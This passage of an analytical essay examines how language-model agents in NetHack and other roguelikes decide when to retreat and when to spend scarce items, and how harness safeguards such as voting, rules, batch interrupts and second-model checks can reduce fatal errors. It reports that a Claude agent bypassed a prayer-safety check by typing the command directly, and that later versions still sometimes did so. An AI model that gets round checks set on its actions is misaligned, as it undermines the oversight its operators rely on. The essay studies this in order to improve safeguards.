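Some of the best-documented anecdotes come from Glyphbox, a harness Kenny described in January 2026 in *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* Glyphbox gives the model functions for finding a path and exploring a level, so the model can write a short program instead of naming every step. It also shortens older observations and lets the model keep notes. Kenny ran GPT-5.2 through 37 games. The best reached dungeon level 10 and 12.56% progression, but average progression was only 2.56%.

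Kenny observed that most of the models he tried rushed downward with characters too weak for the levels they reached. This fits the low average and the occasional deep run, but he did not count how many deaths it caused. The models may have judged the danger poorly, or they may have treated depth as the goal, in which case they could have judged the danger correctly and accepted it.

Glyphbox also shows how a harness can delay the decision to retreat. A model can write a loop that keeps attacking a monster while the character's hit points stay above a chosen limit. The loop saves many model calls and can be quite safe against a single known opponent. The monster in the dice example does at most 12 damage per attack, so a loop that continues only at 13 hit points or more cannot end in death.

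The guarantee no longer holds when another monster arrives. If a second monster of the same kind joins the fight while the character has 13 hit points, the character has a 24% chance of dying before the loop can check again. A cockatrice is worse. Slow petrification barely changes hit points, so the loop would keep attacking during the time the model still had to find a cure. If the loop makes the character hit the cockatrice bare-handed, the character turns to stone at once.

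The harness in *PRO-LONG* has stronger safeguards against this. It interrupts a batch of commands when the character takes damage, a new monster appears, or an action uses up several turns. The model can then reconsider, although it may still keep fighting.

In one position from the same experiments, a troll stood next to the model's character, which had 11 of 40 hit points left. An ordinary troll attacks three times a turn and can do 28 or more damage, so it could have killed the character on the next turn. The character also had too many hit points to pray safely. The model zapped the troll with a wand of polymorph, which turns a monster into another one at random.

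Using the wand to replace the troll with a random monster seems reasonable, since most monsters in the game are weaker than a troll and the replacement would probably be less dangerous. But the decision came late. If there was a way to leave, a character who had left at 30 hit points would not have needed the wand. Whether leaving then was the better choice depends on where the stairs were, how fast the character could move and what else it was carrying.

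The game in which Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to level 11 also ended with an attempt to escape. Singh and colleagues report that the agent had written a program to control its character, with a check that blocked prayers rated too risky. At 3 of 18 hit points, the agent bypassed this check by typing the prayer command directly, and the character died while praying. Three hit points count as major trouble, so the prayer probably failed for another reason, most likely because the prayer timeout was still too high. By then the character may have had no good choice left, which would make the descent to level 11 the more serious error.

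In a later game, the same agent waited to pray until its program allowed it, at 8 of 94 hit points. The god healed it completely, and it went on to score 25,822 points. Waiting that long was risky, because many monsters at that stage can do 8 damage in a turn. The two games also differed in far more than the timing of the prayer. For example, the later character had five times as many hit points. Singh and colleagues add that later versions of the agent still sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying.

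Poor scores can also have causes unrelated to danger. *Leaderboard*, a page of experimental results from May 2026, compares Rog-O-Matic with five small language models on *Rogue*, with ten minutes for each game. Rog-O-Matic reached dungeon levels 4 to 9 in its five games, while no language model got deeper than level 2. But 21 of the 25 language-model games ended because the character had not moved for 50 turns or the time had run out. An agent stuck in a room has faced few decisions about retreat, and a slow model with a time limit gets into far fewer fights than a fast program.

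Benchmarks outside roguelikes come somewhat closer to measuring such decisions. *DungeonBench* (2026) tests language models on combat in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. It includes single fights and a track in which the same characters go through several fights in a day, averaging 328 to 391 decisions per game. A model that wins the first fight with its party nearly dead may therefore lose the next. The benchmark reports wins, remaining hit points and the number of survivors, which helps separate a safe victory from a lucky one. A defeat is harder to interpret, because it may come from a misread rule, a bad route or a slow loss of hit points.

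*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies a simpler form of retreat in agents that use software tools. It adds quitting to the agent's possible actions, so the agent can end a task when it recognises that continuing would be too risky. This is a useful test of whether a model detects danger at all. A NetHack character has no equivalent safe exit, because leaving the dungeon ends the run. It has to rest, prepare and go back down after each retreat, so a model that is good at quitting might still be poor at deciding when to return.

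An experimenter could measure retreat decisions in NetHack more directly by copying the game mid-fight and playing out each option many times. In the example with a two-attack escape, about 75 trials of each option would usually be enough to show that leaving now, with a 2% risk, is safer than fighting to the end, with a 14% risk. Telling the 11% risk of leaving a turn later from the 14% risk of staying would take about 1,500 trials of each. The test would therefore find serious mistakes fairly quickly, and the choices it couldn't settle would mostly matter less.

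## Saving and spending scarce items

A scroll of teleportation gets a character out of one bad fight, so a player with only one scroll must decide which fight to use it in. Hoarding means keeping an item past the point where using it would raise the chance of winning the run. A prudent player also saves items, but only while they would be more useful later than now. Failing to stockpile is the opposite mistake, in which a player leaves useful items on the floor or uses them against dangers the character would probably have survived anyway.

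*NAIL* (2019) describes a program for text adventures whose "Hoarder" module gives the command "take all" at every new location. This is collecting, and it would become hoarding in the sense used here if the program later left an item unused that could have saved it.

### When to use one escape item

Suppose a character has one escape item and faces a known number of emergencies. The risk of death in each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50%, and the player learns it before deciding whether to use the item. Using the item removes that risk completely.

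Without the item, the character survives an average emergency 75% of the time, so the chance of surviving *n* of them is *U*_*n* = 0.75^*n*. Let *V*_*n* be the chance with the item and the best possible timing. In an emergency with risk *r*, with *n* left including this one, using the item gives a survival chance of *U*_(*n*−1), and keeping it gives (1 − *r*)*V*_(*n*−1). The player should therefore use the item when

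*r* > 1 − *U*_(*n*−1)/*V*_(*n*−1).

The thresholds are calculated backwards from the last emergency. The item has no later use there, so the threshold is zero and *V*₁ = 1. With two emergencies left, using the item now leaves a 75% chance of surviving the last one, while keeping it makes the last one safe. The threshold is therefore 1 − 0.75/1, or 25%.

Half of first emergencies carry a risk above 25%. In those, the player uses the item and survives both emergencies 75% of the time. In the other half, the player keeps the item, faces an average risk of 12.5%, and survives both 87.5% of the time. The average survival rate is *V*₂ = 81.25%, compared with 56.25% for a player who never uses the item. With three emergencies left, the threshold for using the item is 1 − 0.5625/0.8125, or about 31%.

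| Emergencies left, including this one | Use the item above this risk | Survival with the item | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 56% |
| 3 | 31% | 64% | 42% |
| 5 | 36% | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% | 6% |

The player should therefore save a scarce item early in the run and become more willing to use it as fewer emergencies remain. With ten emergencies still ahead, the player should keep the item even at a 40% risk of death. In the last emergency, the player should use it even if the risk is only 1%.

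Using the item at all matters more than when it is used. Over two emergencies, a player who uses it in the first one, whatever the risk, survives 75% of the time, compared with 56% for a player who never uses it and 81% for one who times it best. A player who uses it only when the risk is above 40% survives 69% of the time.

An item still in the pack at death did not help that run, but that doesn't prove keeping it was a mistake. Even under the best rule for two emergencies, a third of deaths happen with the item unused, because the character sometimes dies in a first emergency that looked mild. For the player who waits for a 40% risk of death before using the item, 84% of deaths happen with it unused.

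A player with more items should be quicker to use one. With three emergencies left, a second escape item lowers the threshold from 31% to 19%. Uncertainty about how many emergencies remain can also lower it. If each emergency has an even chance of being followed by another, the threshold for a single item stays at about 12%.

### Supplies that can be divided

Mathematicians have studied a related question, known as the Bomber Problem, since 1968. An aircraft has to survive for a time *t* while enemies arrive at random, on average one per unit of time. Firing more ammunition at an enemy makes destroying it more likely, and an enemy that survives may shoot the aircraft down. *The Spend-It-All Region and Small Time Results for the Continuous Bomber Problem* (Bartroff, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, 2010) reviews proven results on the best strategy. With a given stock of ammunition, the aircraft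 should fire at least as much at an enemy when less time remains. If it has a larger stock and the same time left, it should keep at least as much in reserve.

It is surprisingly hard to prove that an aircraft with more ammunition should fire at least as much at the next enemy, though this seems equally obvious. According to *The Fighter Problem* (2011), the question was still open for ammunition that comes in whole units, as scrolls and potions do.

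Bartroff, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn also found when the aircraft should fire everything at once. If every surviving enemy is certain to kill, their formula implies that the aircraft should fire its whole stock whenever doing so would destroy the present enemy with a probability of at most 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the expected number of further enemies. That limit is 50% when *t* is 1 and 91% when *t* is 0.1. *A Proof of the Bomber Problem's Spend-It-All Conjecture* (Bartroff, 2011) completed the result for enemies that sometimes miss.

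A small supply is thus not worth splitting. A NetHack player with a few weak attack items is often better off using them all on the current monster, since half of them might not be enough to survive either this fight or the next. However, the theory assumes that all enemies are equally dangerous, and the player has more reason to save items if the next level is much more dangerous than this one.

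### What NetHack complicates

The calculation assumes that the player knows what the item does, and the Ranger with the potion of sleeping may not have known. A player with two copies of an unknown scroll can read one in a quiet place to learn what the other does. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of a player who drinks a potion, finds that it paralyses, and later throws others like it at enemies.

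Some ways of identifying items use fewer resources. A rule-based bot in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) used shop prices, engraved with unknown wands to see what happened, and used altars to find out which items were cursed. It also reasoned by elimination, since each description belongs to only one kind of potion.

Weight limits how much a player can save. In older versions of NetHack, an ordinary character burns about one unit of nutrition per turn, and a food ration provides 800. A run of 40,000 turns would take about fifty rations, which together weigh as much as the strongest character can carry, so the player has to keep finding food along the way. A player with a nearly full pack also gives up less by using an item, because keeping it could mean leaving the next useful one behind.

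Theft and destruction also reduce the value of waiting. Nymphs steal items, fire burns scrolls and boils potions, and electricity can destroy wands. If the escape item has a 20% chance of disappearing before the last of two emergencies, the threshold for using it in the first one falls from 25% to 21%. With a 50% chance of loss, it falls to 14%. The ordinary risk of loss is thus a weak reason to use an item early, but a player about to fight a fire-breathing monster has a good reason to use scrolls first or leave them somewhere safe.

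Most corpses become dangerous to eat after about fifty turns, so a player can't save them. Rations keep for the whole run, although an old one occasionally makes the character ill. It usually makes sense to eat a fresh, safe corpse early and save the rations.

Eating too early risks choking. In older versions, the word "Hungry" appears on the screen when 150 units of nutrition are left, about 750 turns into a run if the character has eaten nothing. Hunger does no harm at that point, so a player with rations can wait until then to eat. A player without rations has about 100 turns before the character grows weak, and about 50 more before it starts to faint.

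Prayer is another remedy for a weak character, and it recharges. Players commonly wait about 1,000 turns between prayers to be safe. In the two-emergency example, if the item has an even chance of being ready again for the last emergency, the threshold for using it in the first drops from 25% to 12.5%. Using something that recharges gives up less future protection, and a prayer that has been ready for 5,000 turns is partly wasted.

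In NetHack, a player who prays to fix hunger can't rely on prayer again for low hit points within the next few hundred turns. On a quiet upper level, a weak character can pray and save its rations. Just before a dangerous descent, it would do better to eat and save the prayer, because food can't restore hit points in a fight. Prayer fails in Gehennom, so the player needs other supplies to replace it there.

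### What agents do with food

Kenny noticed that most of the models he tried with Glyphbox, his NetHack harness, ignored food until the character was hungry, while GPT-5.2 stockpiled it. This is an impression from watching games, not a count of meals or starvation deaths. It is unclear whether the other models carried rations and ate them late, which is harmless, or failed to stockpile and looked for food only when the hunger warning appeared.

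GPT-5.2's habit of saving food was sensible for a long run. It is hard to say whether it helped, because many of its characters probably died before a large store could matter.

The number of starvation deaths can mislead for the same reason. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) tracked what killed reinforcement learning agents during training. Starvation became a less common cause of death, probably because the agents descended and died in combat before they could starve. In two of the tasks, the agents also quickly learned to avoid rotten corpses, but food poisoning became prominent again towards the end of training.

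Some models put off restocking in other settings too. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a benchmark in which models manage a company's finances, describes a run where Qwen3.5-397B made repeated forecasts but delayed raising money until the cash was nearly gone. This looks much like ignoring food until the hunger warning, though it is one case, chosen to illustrate a failure. The model was also working from an optimistic plan it had never checked against the company's records, so it may have misjudged how long its cash would last.

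### Potions in Slay the Spire 2

Nobody appears to have published a count of what NetHack characters were carrying when they died. A final log, such as the Ranger's, lists the character's possessions, but it can't show whether the player knew what an item was or had a turn in which to use it.

*Slay the Spire 2*, a roguelike card game, is a simpler setting. The player fights battles with a deck of cards and carries a few single-use potions. *DemoEvolve* (2026) points out that potions and health carry over between fights, so a choice in one battle can affect survival many floors later.

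In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train networks that won 62 to 77% of runs at the highest difficulty without search. The two final boss fights accounted for 47 to 68% of the losses, depending on the character. With the Defect character, 7% of runs ended before those fights. Of the runs that reached them, 3% ended at the first boss, and 14% of the rest ended at the second.

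When danger comes this late, the player has reason to save items for longer than the table of thresholds suggests. In the two-emergency example, if the last emergency always carried a 50% risk, the player should never use the item in the first one. But the player should not save any items during the last boss fight, because nothing comes after it.

The networks received almost no direct instruction about potions. Their training rewarded progress and winning, with a penalty of 0.1 for discarding a potion without soon taking a new one, compared with a total reward of about 7 for a won run. The penalty discouraged waste, but the networks had to learn from the results of their fights when to drink potions. Their high win rates suggest that they learned to use potions at least tolerably well, although strong decks and good card play could make up for poor timing.

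The evidence on language models is anecdotal. The blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2, and What It Says About AI in Science* (2026) describes a fight in which Claude Opus 4.6 weakened a strong enemy, drank a potion that raised its strength for one turn, and then played a card that attacked twice. This was good timing, because the potion strengthened both attacks. The same post reports that the models kept refusing new cards to keep the deck small, which makes sense late in a run but is fatal early on, when the starting cards are weak. Saving items makes sense early and becomes a mistake later, but in both cases a player can know a sound rule and apply it at the wrong stage.

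*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) released a larger dataset of 298 complete *Slay the Spire 2* runs by language-model agents, with the prompts for their decisions. A researcher could use it to count the potions left at each death and check whether the agent had a chance to drink them in the last fight.

### Overspending and unused options

Studies of other limited budgets offer little evidence that language models generally save too much. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, to build a cheap replacement for a language model. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the limit, and eight of those ended without the required output. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that used it all up by making thousands of model calls. The agents had tools for tracking their spending,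 so a lack of information does not fully explain the failures.

*Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) reports a similar link between spending and losing. Across 4,752 rounds with twelve models, the two that never exceeded their resource limits also won most often. But exceeding a stated limit breaks a rule, and a model that follows rules well may win for other reasons. Neither study tested whether a model would keep a last reserve too long.

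*R^3-Bench* (2026), which comes closer to the timing problem, had models divide one budget across six problems and compared their results with those of an ideal allocation. When the models could try the problems and watch the remaining budget, four of them substantially changed strategy in only 38.5 to 63.4% of their attempts, and two others never did. An agent that sticks to its initial plan might keep saving a scroll after its situation becomes desperate, or keep spending after its supplies run low.

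An item can also go unused by oversight. *TowerMind* (2026), a test of language models in a tower-defence game, found that the models often failed to use or understand all the available actions. A NetHack agent that dies with a scroll of teleportation may have overvalued it, forgotten it, or failed to see that the fight was dangerous. Each of these errors needs a different remedy, but the inventory at death is the same for all three.

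### How to measure hoarding

The test for retreat decisions, which plays out each option from copies of the same game, would also work for hoarding. The copies would start at moments when the character is in danger and holds a known, usable escape item. The agent would have to use the item in some copies and keep it through the emergency in the others. If using it clearly gives better results, and the agent had chosen to keep it in the original game, that choice fits the definition of hoarding. The test would also find items that the agent used too early.

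Since most agents rarely win, the natural measure for these continuations is survival for some number of turns. Each continuation has to run long enough to include the later emergencies for which the agent might be saving the item. If it ends soon after the emergency, saving can never help, and the test will misclassify prudent stockpiling as hoarding.

An experimenter could separate hoarding from oversight by repeating the original decision with a reminder that lists the usable items. Another version could also state the risk of death. If the agent uses the scroll after the reminder alone, it had probably overlooked it. If it uses the scroll only when told the risk, it had misjudged the danger. An agent that still keeps the scroll when using it would be better is hoarding.

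An easier preliminary test would describe the two-emergency problem to a model in text, vary the risk in the first emergency, and record the risk at which the model switches from keeping the item to using it. The correct threshold is 25%. A model that switches near there but still dies in NetHack with usable scrolls would need help detecting danger or tracking its inventory more than advice about when to save items.

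## Ways to make fatal errors rarer

An agent that misjudges a fight or forgets a scroll can still survive if something catches the error before the game carries out the command. A majority vote can outweigh one bad answer, a fixed rule can override it, and a check can hold back a risky command. The most impressive results for voting come from puzzles, and how well they apply to roguelikes depends largely on how closely a dungeon resembles a puzzle.

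### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers.

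MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out earlier reasoning, so mistakes in that reasoning can't lead to new ones. MAKER runs the same prompt several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other.

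Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*) × *p*^*w*. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one, whatever the value of *w*. The total chances of a right and a wrong decision must therefore have the same ratio, and since they add up to 1,

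chance of choosing the right answer = 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For a model that gets 99% of single votes right, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong decisions | Chance of no error in a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

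If each vote is right 99% of the time, raising the required lead by one vote makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer and takes about one more call per step. GPT-4.1 mini made about one error per thousand votes when its responses were short. At that rate, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, would give about 99.9%.

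The steps have to be small because a model with 99% accuracy per move would rarely get 1,000 moves right in one call, let alone produce the same correct list three times. Solving the puzzle with 1,000 moves per call would be more than 10,000 times as expensive by the paper's cost formula.

The formula also assumes that an error in one vote doesn't make an error in the next more likely. This was nearly true. In two separate trials on 10,000 sampled positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. But when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than if errors were independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted and asks again, which removed some of these shared errors.

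One step still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and so chose an illegal move. Two of those answers gave the same move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates. With a looser rule for matching answers, the wrong move would have had more votes.

### When most votes are wrong

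*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applies the same kind of voting to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue pieces must swap places along a single row by sliding and jumping, moving only forward. With 12 pieces of each colour, the solution takes 168 moves, far fewer than the million in the Hanoi puzzle. Yet the model o4-mini, voting on every move with a required lead of three votes, solved it in only 16% of runs.

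The model made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes on such a step makes an error more likely. If 40% of votes are right, a single vote gives a 40% chance of the right move, but requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. One such step is enough to ruin a run even if every other step is perfect. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck, because each call receives only the current position and cannot detect an earlier call's mistake.

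Their remedy, LEAD, first collects several ordinary votes and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, LEAD asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then takes a vote among the remaining sequences' moves for the current step. This helps because the difficulty of a step depends on where the model starts. On the hardest step of a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

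With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 12-piece puzzle in 56% of runs and the 13-piece puzzle in 76%. The 12-piece solution used about 5.6 million tokens, compared with 1.3 million for ordinary voting.

LEAD doesn't look ahead when the votes agree, so it also fails when they agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 votes will all agree on it about 17% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé had this problem on the largest puzzles and raised the number of initial votes to 70, which made false agreement much rarer. For GPT-5.2 on the 17-piece puzzle, the cost rose to 21 times that of ordinary voting.

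Most of o4-mini's errors came from miscopying the position. It would choose a legal move and then leave out one piece from a long row of identical pieces. NetHack tracks the game state itself, so a model can't corrupt it this way, though it can still corrupt its own notes. In NetHack too, an average error rate can hide a few situations in which a model is nearly always wrong.

### Voting on NetHack moves

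*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Lyzr, lists what voting requires. Every step must have one correct answer that someone could check. A single vote must be right more than half the time, errors must be independent, and voters who make a mistake must not settle on the same wrong answer.

Errors in NetHack are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model share false beliefs. In a run with 2,000 dangerous decisions and a 1% chance of a fatal error at each, an agent that doesn't use voting has almost no chance of surviving. If the errors were independent, voting until one action leads by three votes would raise that chance to 99.8%. But if one error in ten is shared by every copy, voting can't remove those shared errors, and the agent survives 14% of runs, however many votes it collects.

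Voting also can't supply facts that every copy of the model lacks. The game doesn't display the prayer timeout, and a pink potion looks the same to every copy. If none of them has any evidence about what the potion does, a hundred votes that it heals are no more reliable than one. In the Hanoi puzzle, by contrast, the prompt contains all the information the model needs.

Many NetHack positions have several good moves, which can split the vote. Suppose 40% of votes are for fighting on and 60% are for escaping, divided equally between stairs, a scroll, prayer and Elbereth at 15% each. If an option needs a lead of three votes to win, fighting wins about nine times in ten, even though most votes are for escaping. A harness could avoid this by first holding a vote only on whether to fight or escape. Escaping would then win 77% of the time, and a second vote could decide how.

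Voting also cannot remove bad luck. In the earlier example, retreating exposes the character to two attacks and carries a 2% risk of death, even if every voter correctly chooses to retreat.

NetHack has some advantages over the Hanoi puzzle. Monsters don't move while the votes come in, so voting costs money but uses no turns. A character with plenty of hit points can also survive many wrong moves, so an agent doesn't need a perfect record. The MAKER experiment required a perfect record, but the puzzle itself doesn't, since a player can always take back a legal move. In NetHack, far fewer decisions have to be right, but the player can't take those back.

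Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy in advance and tested only whether the model could carry it out, whereas a NetHack player has to work out the strategy during the game. Voting therefore suits narrow factual questions better than choosing a move. For example, "Is it safe to touch this corpse with bare hands?" has one right answer, which most current models probably know. GPT-4o could explain the danger of rotten food in a quiz but ate it when playing. A separate call about only the food might have helped the model use that knowledge before eating.

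### Emergency rules in hand-written bots

A hand-written bot follows its rules even in the middle of a fight. In *AutoAscend*, the bot that won the 2021 competition, each strategy has a condition for starting it and the behaviour that follows, and one strategy can interrupt another. The bot's programmers explain in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that combat takes priority over exploring a level when a monster appears, and that emergency healing, which uses potions, spells and prayer, takes priority over combat.

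During combat, the bot scores 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, write "Elbereth", or wait. It estimates damage with formulas taken from NetHack's code. It also avoids hitting certain monsters at close range, including the floating eye and the gas spore, which explodes when it dies.

AutoAscend eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, and stored rations when it becomes hungry. As a last resort, it prays when it is fainting, but never within 500 turns of its previous prayer. NetHackWiki's *Standard strategy* gives human players more cautious advice, which is to pray when they are weak with hunger, a stage before fainting, and at most once every 1,000 turns.

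An early version of BotHack (2014), written by Jan Krajicek, had no limit on prayers. According to the development log, it ran blindly around the first level until it was starving, then prayed for food until the god struck it down. Praying is a good response to starvation, but the bot also needed a rule for what to do when it had just prayed.

A later version of BotHack became the first bot to win NetHack, in 2015. According to NetHackWiki, it won on the public server acehack.de. The bot relied on farming, which means repeatedly collecting rewards from the same safe arrangement. *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on a later NetHack bot, attributes the win mostly to an exploit that no longer works. The win shows how much a player can gain from a safe source of supplies, but it is weak evidence of how well BotHack's emergency rules would protect a character in the current game.

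### What the rules leave out

Results from the competition's final round suggest that rules can nearly eliminate a danger that programmers anticipate. In up to 12,288 games, AutoAscend died of food poisoning 60 times and never choked. The fourth-placed hand-written bot died of food poisoning 630 times. The bots differed in many other ways, so better food rules may explain only part of the gap.

AutoAscend's character fainted from hunger at least once in 93% of games. It starved in 567 of the games, and 32% of its recorded deaths carried the note "while fainted from lack of food". Waiting until the character faints before praying leaves it helpless at unpredictable moments, when any nearby monster can attack.

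A second rule probably made the hunger worse. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes AutoAscend as staying on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience level 8, then descending quickly. This protects a weak character from dangerous monsters, but the first level has little food. The competition report suggests that several bots fainted so often because they stayed near the surface. Letting characters descend early when they were running out of food might have saved some of them, though it would have exposed them to stronger monsters.

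Another 204 games ended with an angry god. Some of these deaths may come from the 500-turn limit on prayer, which is short by human standards. The limit may still be reasonable, since a fainting character with no food will probably die if it doesn't pray.

For a player who wins 1% of runs, a list of rules that prevents 90% of deaths at every stage would raise the win rate to 63%, and one that prevents 99% would raise it to 95%. The first few rules are easy to write because a handful of monsters and mistakes cause so many of the deaths. The last 10% of deaths may come from hundreds of rare combinations, and a bot that survives the early levels meets dangers its programmers have never seen it face.

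Rules also have to cover every command that leads to the same danger. A ban on picking up cockatrice corpses without gloves does not protect a character who kicks one barefoot. A programmer could write a broader rule against any bare contact with the corpse, but the bot would then need to work out which commands cause contact.

One competition team, RAPH, took the opposite approach and used a trained neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploration, food and the inventory. The network also controlled when the character prayed or wrote "Elbereth". RAPH won the prize for neural agents, but its median score was about a third of AutoAscend's. Too much else differed between the two programs to say whether the network fought worse than rules would have.

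A language model can use rules like AutoAscend's if the harness enforces them. Claude Opus 5.5 had a check on unsafe prayers in its own program, but it died after typing the prayer command directly, bypassing the check. Blocking the command in the harness would have enforced the rule, but it would also have prevented a desperate prayer when nothing else could help. A harness could allow such exceptions after a second check.

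### Stopping a batch of commands

A model that queues ten commands chooses all ten from one view of the screen. Suppose a character with 20 hit points has just started eight queued commands when the monster from the earlier fight arrives and begins to attack. The monster hits 60% of the time for the total of two dice. If none of the queued commands deals with it, the character has about a 90% chance of dying before the queue is empty.

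If the harness stops the queue at the first damage, the character still has at least 8 hit points, and the model can choose what to do next. If it stops when the monster comes into view, the character still has all 20. The harness in *PRO-LONG* does both. NetHack itself interrupts a command such as resting for twenty turns when a hostile monster appears, but that doesn't help if the harness sends twenty separate commands.

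The choice of triggers determines which dangers the model sees. Damage and new monsters are good signs of an ordinary fight, but neither occurs when a character walks up to a cockatrice corpse, and an invisible monster triggers nothing until it hits. A harness could also stop for any unfamiliar message, but this would require more model calls. If it stops too often, the model gains little from queuing commands.

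### Confirmation prompts and second opinions

NetHack requires the player to confirm some commands, such as praying or attacking a peaceful monster. The prompt gives a careful player a moment to think, but a player who has seen it many times may answer "yes" out of habit. A language model may queue the prayer command and the answer together, confirming the prayer before seeing the prompt.

A harness can close this gap by rejecting any batch that contains both a risky command and its confirmation. It can also require more than a yes, such as making the model state the character's hit points and the turn of its last prayer before it can pray again. The harness could compare these with its own log, which would catch a prayer based on a misremembered number but not one based on a correct number and a poor understanding of the rules. No published experiment appears to have measured how many deaths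 such prompts would prevent in NetHack.

A second model can judge the reasons as well as the numbers. The best available evidence for this comes from outside games. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, mostly on questions that required searching the web. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An independent model that read this evidence could therefore have caught many of the errors.

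Wang and colleagues did not run such a judge, so their study shows only that there were errors for a judge to find. It also covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often a judge would have objected to a sound decision. Claude, a language model, did the annotation and rated its confidence as high in fewer than half of the records.

Timing is a larger problem for a roguelike, because a NetHack agent needs the evidence before the fatal command, while the study counts evidence that appeared at any time before the run failed. Mistakes typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run and became visible only much later. Agents noticed that something was wrong in 31% of runs, but none of their responses removed the error. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own earlier state, which permanent death rules out, would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs.

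The second opinion should preferably come from a different model. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with mostly different steps of Checkers Jumping, so one model may catch an error that every copy of another would repeat. Even a different model can't supply a fact missing from the screen, and two models that learned NetHack from the same guides may share misconceptions.

### Which actions to check

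Checking every action with a second model call is simple but doubles the number of calls. At five seconds per call, a run of 100,000 actions takes about six days with one call per action and about twelve with two. If the harness checks only 2,000 dangerous decisions, the second calls add less than three hours.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose each of the 2,000 dangerous decisions has a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal error, and the checker catches 80% of these errors but also flags 5% of sound actions. Over a full-length run, it would raise about three justified alarms, along with about 100 false ones if it checks only the dangerous decisions, or about 5,000 if it checks all 100,000 actions. A model that has overridden hundreds of false alarms without harm may well override a justified one too.

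The savings depend on knowing which decisions are dangerous. With the same checker, the agent's chance of surviving the run would be:

| What the harness checks | Extra calls | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2% |
| Every action | 100,000 | 45% |
| All 2,000 dangerous decisions | 2,000 | 45% |
| 90% of them, with fatal errors spread evenly | 1,800 | 33% |
| 90% of them, but half of the fatal errors are in the other 10% | 1,800 | 9% |

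The last row is probably closest to practice. An agent that decides for itself when to ask for help will ask in fights that look dangerous, where it is already careful, but not about a corpse it has mistaken for a harmless one. LEAD has a similar weakness, since it treats disagreement between votes as the sign of a hard step, so it misses steps where the votes agree and are wrong.

A harness can instead require a check before certain types of command, such as praying, descending, using an unidentified item, or eating, touching or kicking a corpse. a19's winning streak ended when a cockatrice corpse killed a Ranger who had full hit points. A check triggered by low health would not have run before that death, but one triggered by handling corpses might have, if it covered the way she touched this one.

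Choosing which commands to check by type also adds false alarms, because most meals and descents are safe. The harness could reduce them by also using facts it can verify, so that eating a ration from the pack needs no check but eating an old corpse does. But this is again a list of rules, which can cover only the dangers someone has thought of.

An experimenter could look for the others by having the second model review a random 1% of the unchecked actions. In the last row of the table, the chances of fatal error in the unchecked decisions add up to two over a full-length run, so random review would catch about one such error every fifty runs. Most of those runs would already have ended in deaths that reveal the same gaps.

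## Learning from earlier deaths, and what the best of several runs shows

A death that exposes a gap in an agent's rules is useful only if the agent can use the lesson in its next run. A language model can read notes or a recording of the earlier run, or a researcher can train the lesson into the model's weights.

The value of a lesson depends on whether the next run is in a new dungeon or a copy of the old one, which a researcher can create by fixing the seed.

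| Lesson from an earlier run | Helps in a new dungeon | Helps on the same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a cockatrice corpse is deadly | Yes | Yes |
| Pink potions heal | No | Yes |
| The first staircase down is in the east | No | Yes |
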